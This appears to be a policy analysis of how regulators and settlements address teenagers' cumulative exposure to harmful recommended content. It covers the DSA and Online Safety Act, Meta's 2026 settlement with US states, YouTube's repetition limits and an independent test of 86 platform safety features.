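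The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors advise platforms not to recommend content that could put minors at risk, particularly when minors encounter it repeatedly. Examples include content that promotes dieting or unrealistic beauty standards. The guidelines cover all but the smallest platforms that minors can use. They aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with the DSA. They don't define "repeatedly", so one platform could act after three dieting videos in a row and another after 50 in a week.

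### Cumulative harm in British law

The Online Safety Act's definition of harm explicitly includes cumulative harm. This can come from content that someone encounters repeatedly, such as when an algorithm keeps showing it to them, or from a combination of different kinds of content. A platform that children are likely to use must therefore consider whether a series of individually mild videos could harm them.

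Ofcom applies this idea to content that promotes depression and hopelessness and content that stigmatises certain body types, neither of which the Act names. When a platform's assessment finds harmful content of a kind the Act doesn't name, the platform must tell Ofcom what it found and the "incidence" of that content on the service. This is probably the Act's clearest duty to measure content harmful to children, but incidence is a snapshot metric for the whole service, so it doesn't show how exposure is spread across children.

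Ofcom's 2025 code on protecting children recommends that riskier platforms keep content likely to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommended feeds, and make some other harmful content less prominent. A platform that adopts the code's measures counts in law as having met the corresponding safety duties, without having to show that children's exposure fell.

Ofcom's separate code on illegal content comes closer to requiring a result. It recommends that some platforms collect safety metrics whenever they test a change to their recommender, to see whether the change would increase exposure to illegal content. Extending this to content harmful to children would be an obvious next step, since platforms already run the tests. But the metrics cover only the test period, which is often too short for cumulative harm to show up.

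### Meta's settlement with the states

The California trial at which Béjar testified ended on 26 August 2026, less than ten days after it began. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

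Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the new rules for users under 18 in the participating states. Most of them last for ten years. Those on time and recommendations include:

- a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission
- a default block from midnight to 6 am
- prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes
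- an option to use a feed that isn't personalised
- an option to turn off autoplay

A time limit can reduce the number of harmful posts a teenager sees without changing the share of posts that are harmful. Suppose a teenager sees 20 harmful posts an hour. Cutting daily use from three hours to two lowers the count from 60 to 40, but the same limit has no effect on a teenager who already stops after 90 minutes and sees 30. The first teenager may also spend the hour saved on TikTok. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". About $5 billion of the payment depends on competitors accepting similar terms.

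The personalised feed remains the default. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the alternative, due in December 2026, shows only posts from accounts the teenager follows, in chronological order. Teenagers who choose it can still open the algorithmic feed. Few may choose it. *Measuring Risk* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2026) reports that Meta correctly predicted internally that 99% of teenagers would not use an earlier opt-in feature that reminded them to take a break.

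Meta's summary contains one commitment to measuring harm, which is to protect teenagers by "regularly evaluating how often teens are exposed" to potentially harmful experiences. It gives no metric, interval or target, and doesn't promise to publish the results. The terms on age checks are stricter. Within a year, Meta must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, and meet set accuracy thresholds, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta apparently doesn't have to show that teenagers see less harmful content once it has identified them.

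An independent auditor approved by both sides will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. The auditor can report concerns to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

The auditor's task is to evaluate whether Meta has implemented the terms, so a two-hour limit that switches on correctly would pass even if teenagers' sleep and mood didn't improve. Haley Hinkle of the campaign group Fairplay may therefore have been too hopeful when she told Bansal and Hendrix that the auditor would ensure that the protections are "actually effective". Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed independent verification but noted that states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers probably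 won't see the data.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the settlement. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), the law professor Matthew Lawrence calls the settlement a "Trojan horse" for industry self-regulation and says it requires no real disclosure of harm and creates no duty of care. He had spent only an hour reading the agreement. The auditor's access to raw data partly addresses his concern about monitoring, but not his concern about disclosure. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law objects that the settlement leaves personalisation largely intact and relies too much on parents. Her criticism applies more to the feed and autoplay options than to the time limit and night block, which apply by default.

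Greene (2026), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that the settlement subjects every user to age estimation and seems to let attorneys general enforce vague restrictions on "age inappropriate" content. If states did set targets for harmful exposure, someone would have to define harmful content, and a broad definition could push Meta to hide lawful posts that help teenagers.

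Meta also says it will set up an independent research foundation and share data from users who consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The data could help researchers link exposure to outcomes, but the most exposed teenagers may be missing from it, as with other donated data.

### YouTube's limits on repeated videos

Some platforms limited repetition before regulators asked them to. In 2023 YouTube began to reduce how often it recommends certain videos to teenagers, because of the risk of cumulative harm. The policy started with three categories. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens* now lists six, covering videos that:

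- compare physical features and idealise some types
- idealise particular fitness levels or body weights
- show social aggression, such as intimidation
- portray teenagers as cruel, or encourage viewers to ridicule others
- portray delinquency or negative behaviour
- give unrealistic or bad financial advice

YouTube extended the limits to Europe in September 2024 (Euronews, 2024). With this policy, YouTube accepts the main argument for measuring cumulative exposure, but its description of the policy doesn't state how many videos are too many, over what period, or how much teenagers' exposure has fallen.

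The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that YouTube still recommended videos promoting thinness and extreme calorie restriction to simulated teenage accounts, according to OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithm Continues to Recommend Harmful Eating Disorder Content to Teens* (2026), an AI-generated summary that gives no figures. Such a test can show that some of these videos get past YouTube's limits, but not whether teenagers would see more of them without the limits. YouTube could find out with a holdout, a group of accounts to which it doesn't apply the limits.

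### An independent test of 86 safety features

Researchers without access to platform data can still check whether a safety feature works as advertised. Laura Edelson of Northeastern University and colleagues did this for 86 features on four platforms. The testing ran from December 2025 to June 2026, with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*

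The researchers created fake teenage and adult accounts. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* describes the three scenarios they tried: a child using the platform normally, a teenager trying to get around a feature, and a malicious adult trying to bypass a teenager's protections. A feature passed if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it.

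By these criteria, 35 features passed and 51 failed. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives these results by platform:

| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Share that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| YouTube | 22 | 10 | 45% |

The failures in this breakdown add up to 50, one fewer than the published total of 51. Of those 51 features, 34 were broken or trivially easy to get around, nine were missing, and eight worked but were too hard to find or set up. Only one in three tools meant to limit compulsive use passed. TikTok was supposed to block searches about disordered eating, but it showed a teenage account suggested searches drawn from pro-anorexia communities.

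TikTok replied that its own review had confirmed the features were working as intended. YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts reported that the tools gave them confidence. Parents' confidence is weak evidence, because a parent usually can't see whether a filter has failed. Béjar, one of the researchers, later testified against Meta, but the companies could rebut the findings by demonstrating the features.

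An earlier test of Instagram alone (Fairplay, 2025) found that 17% of its safety tools worked as described and 64% were ineffective. In the 2026 test, 31% of Instagram's features passed, but the two tests scored features differently, so the higher figure isn't good evidence of improvement.

The failure rate also doesn't measure harm. A broken comment warning counts as much as a broken block on messages from strangers, and a feature can pass without changing what anyone sees.

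### Requiring a feature or requiring a result

Duties to add a feature are easy to check. A regulator can open a teenage account and see whether a time limit exists, without any access to the platform's data. But a company can comply by adding a feature that hardly anyone uses. Snap's EU risk assessment mentions Family Center, its parental-control tool, more than 40 times. An internal discussion described the tool's original goal as "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to". In a court filing, plaintiffs suing Snap say that less than 0.33% of teenage users were enrolled, though they don't give a date. If those teenagers had typical feeds and the tool removed every harmful item from their feeds, total exposure to harmful items among teenagers would fall by less than 0.33%.

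A company can also make a feature weak on purpose. TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. A tool limited in this way would comply with a law that only required platforms to offer one, but not with a law that required a 20% fall in late-night use.

Defaults solve part of the problem because they reach people who never open the settings. Edelson considers safe defaults one of the few approaches that work very well, and cites Instagram automatically making teenagers' accounts private. But the effects of defaults still need testing, since teenagers may respond by opening an account with a false age.

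If a platform must show a result but labels its own content, it can meet the target by narrowing its definition of harm or using a classifier that misses more harmful content. World events can also raise exposure, so a platform judged by a simple before-and-after comparison might be punished even though its protections worked. A holdout group that doesn't get the protections would avoid that mistake, but it raises the same ethical problems as TikTok's test.

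A workable duty would probably combine the two approaches. A regulator could require platforms to limit repeated dieting videos by default and to report specified results, such as the shares of 13- to 15-year-olds shown more than 20, 50 and 100 of these videos in a week. Independent reviewers would label a random sample of the videos, and platforms would publish the figures every quarter, along with the number of teenagers they cover.
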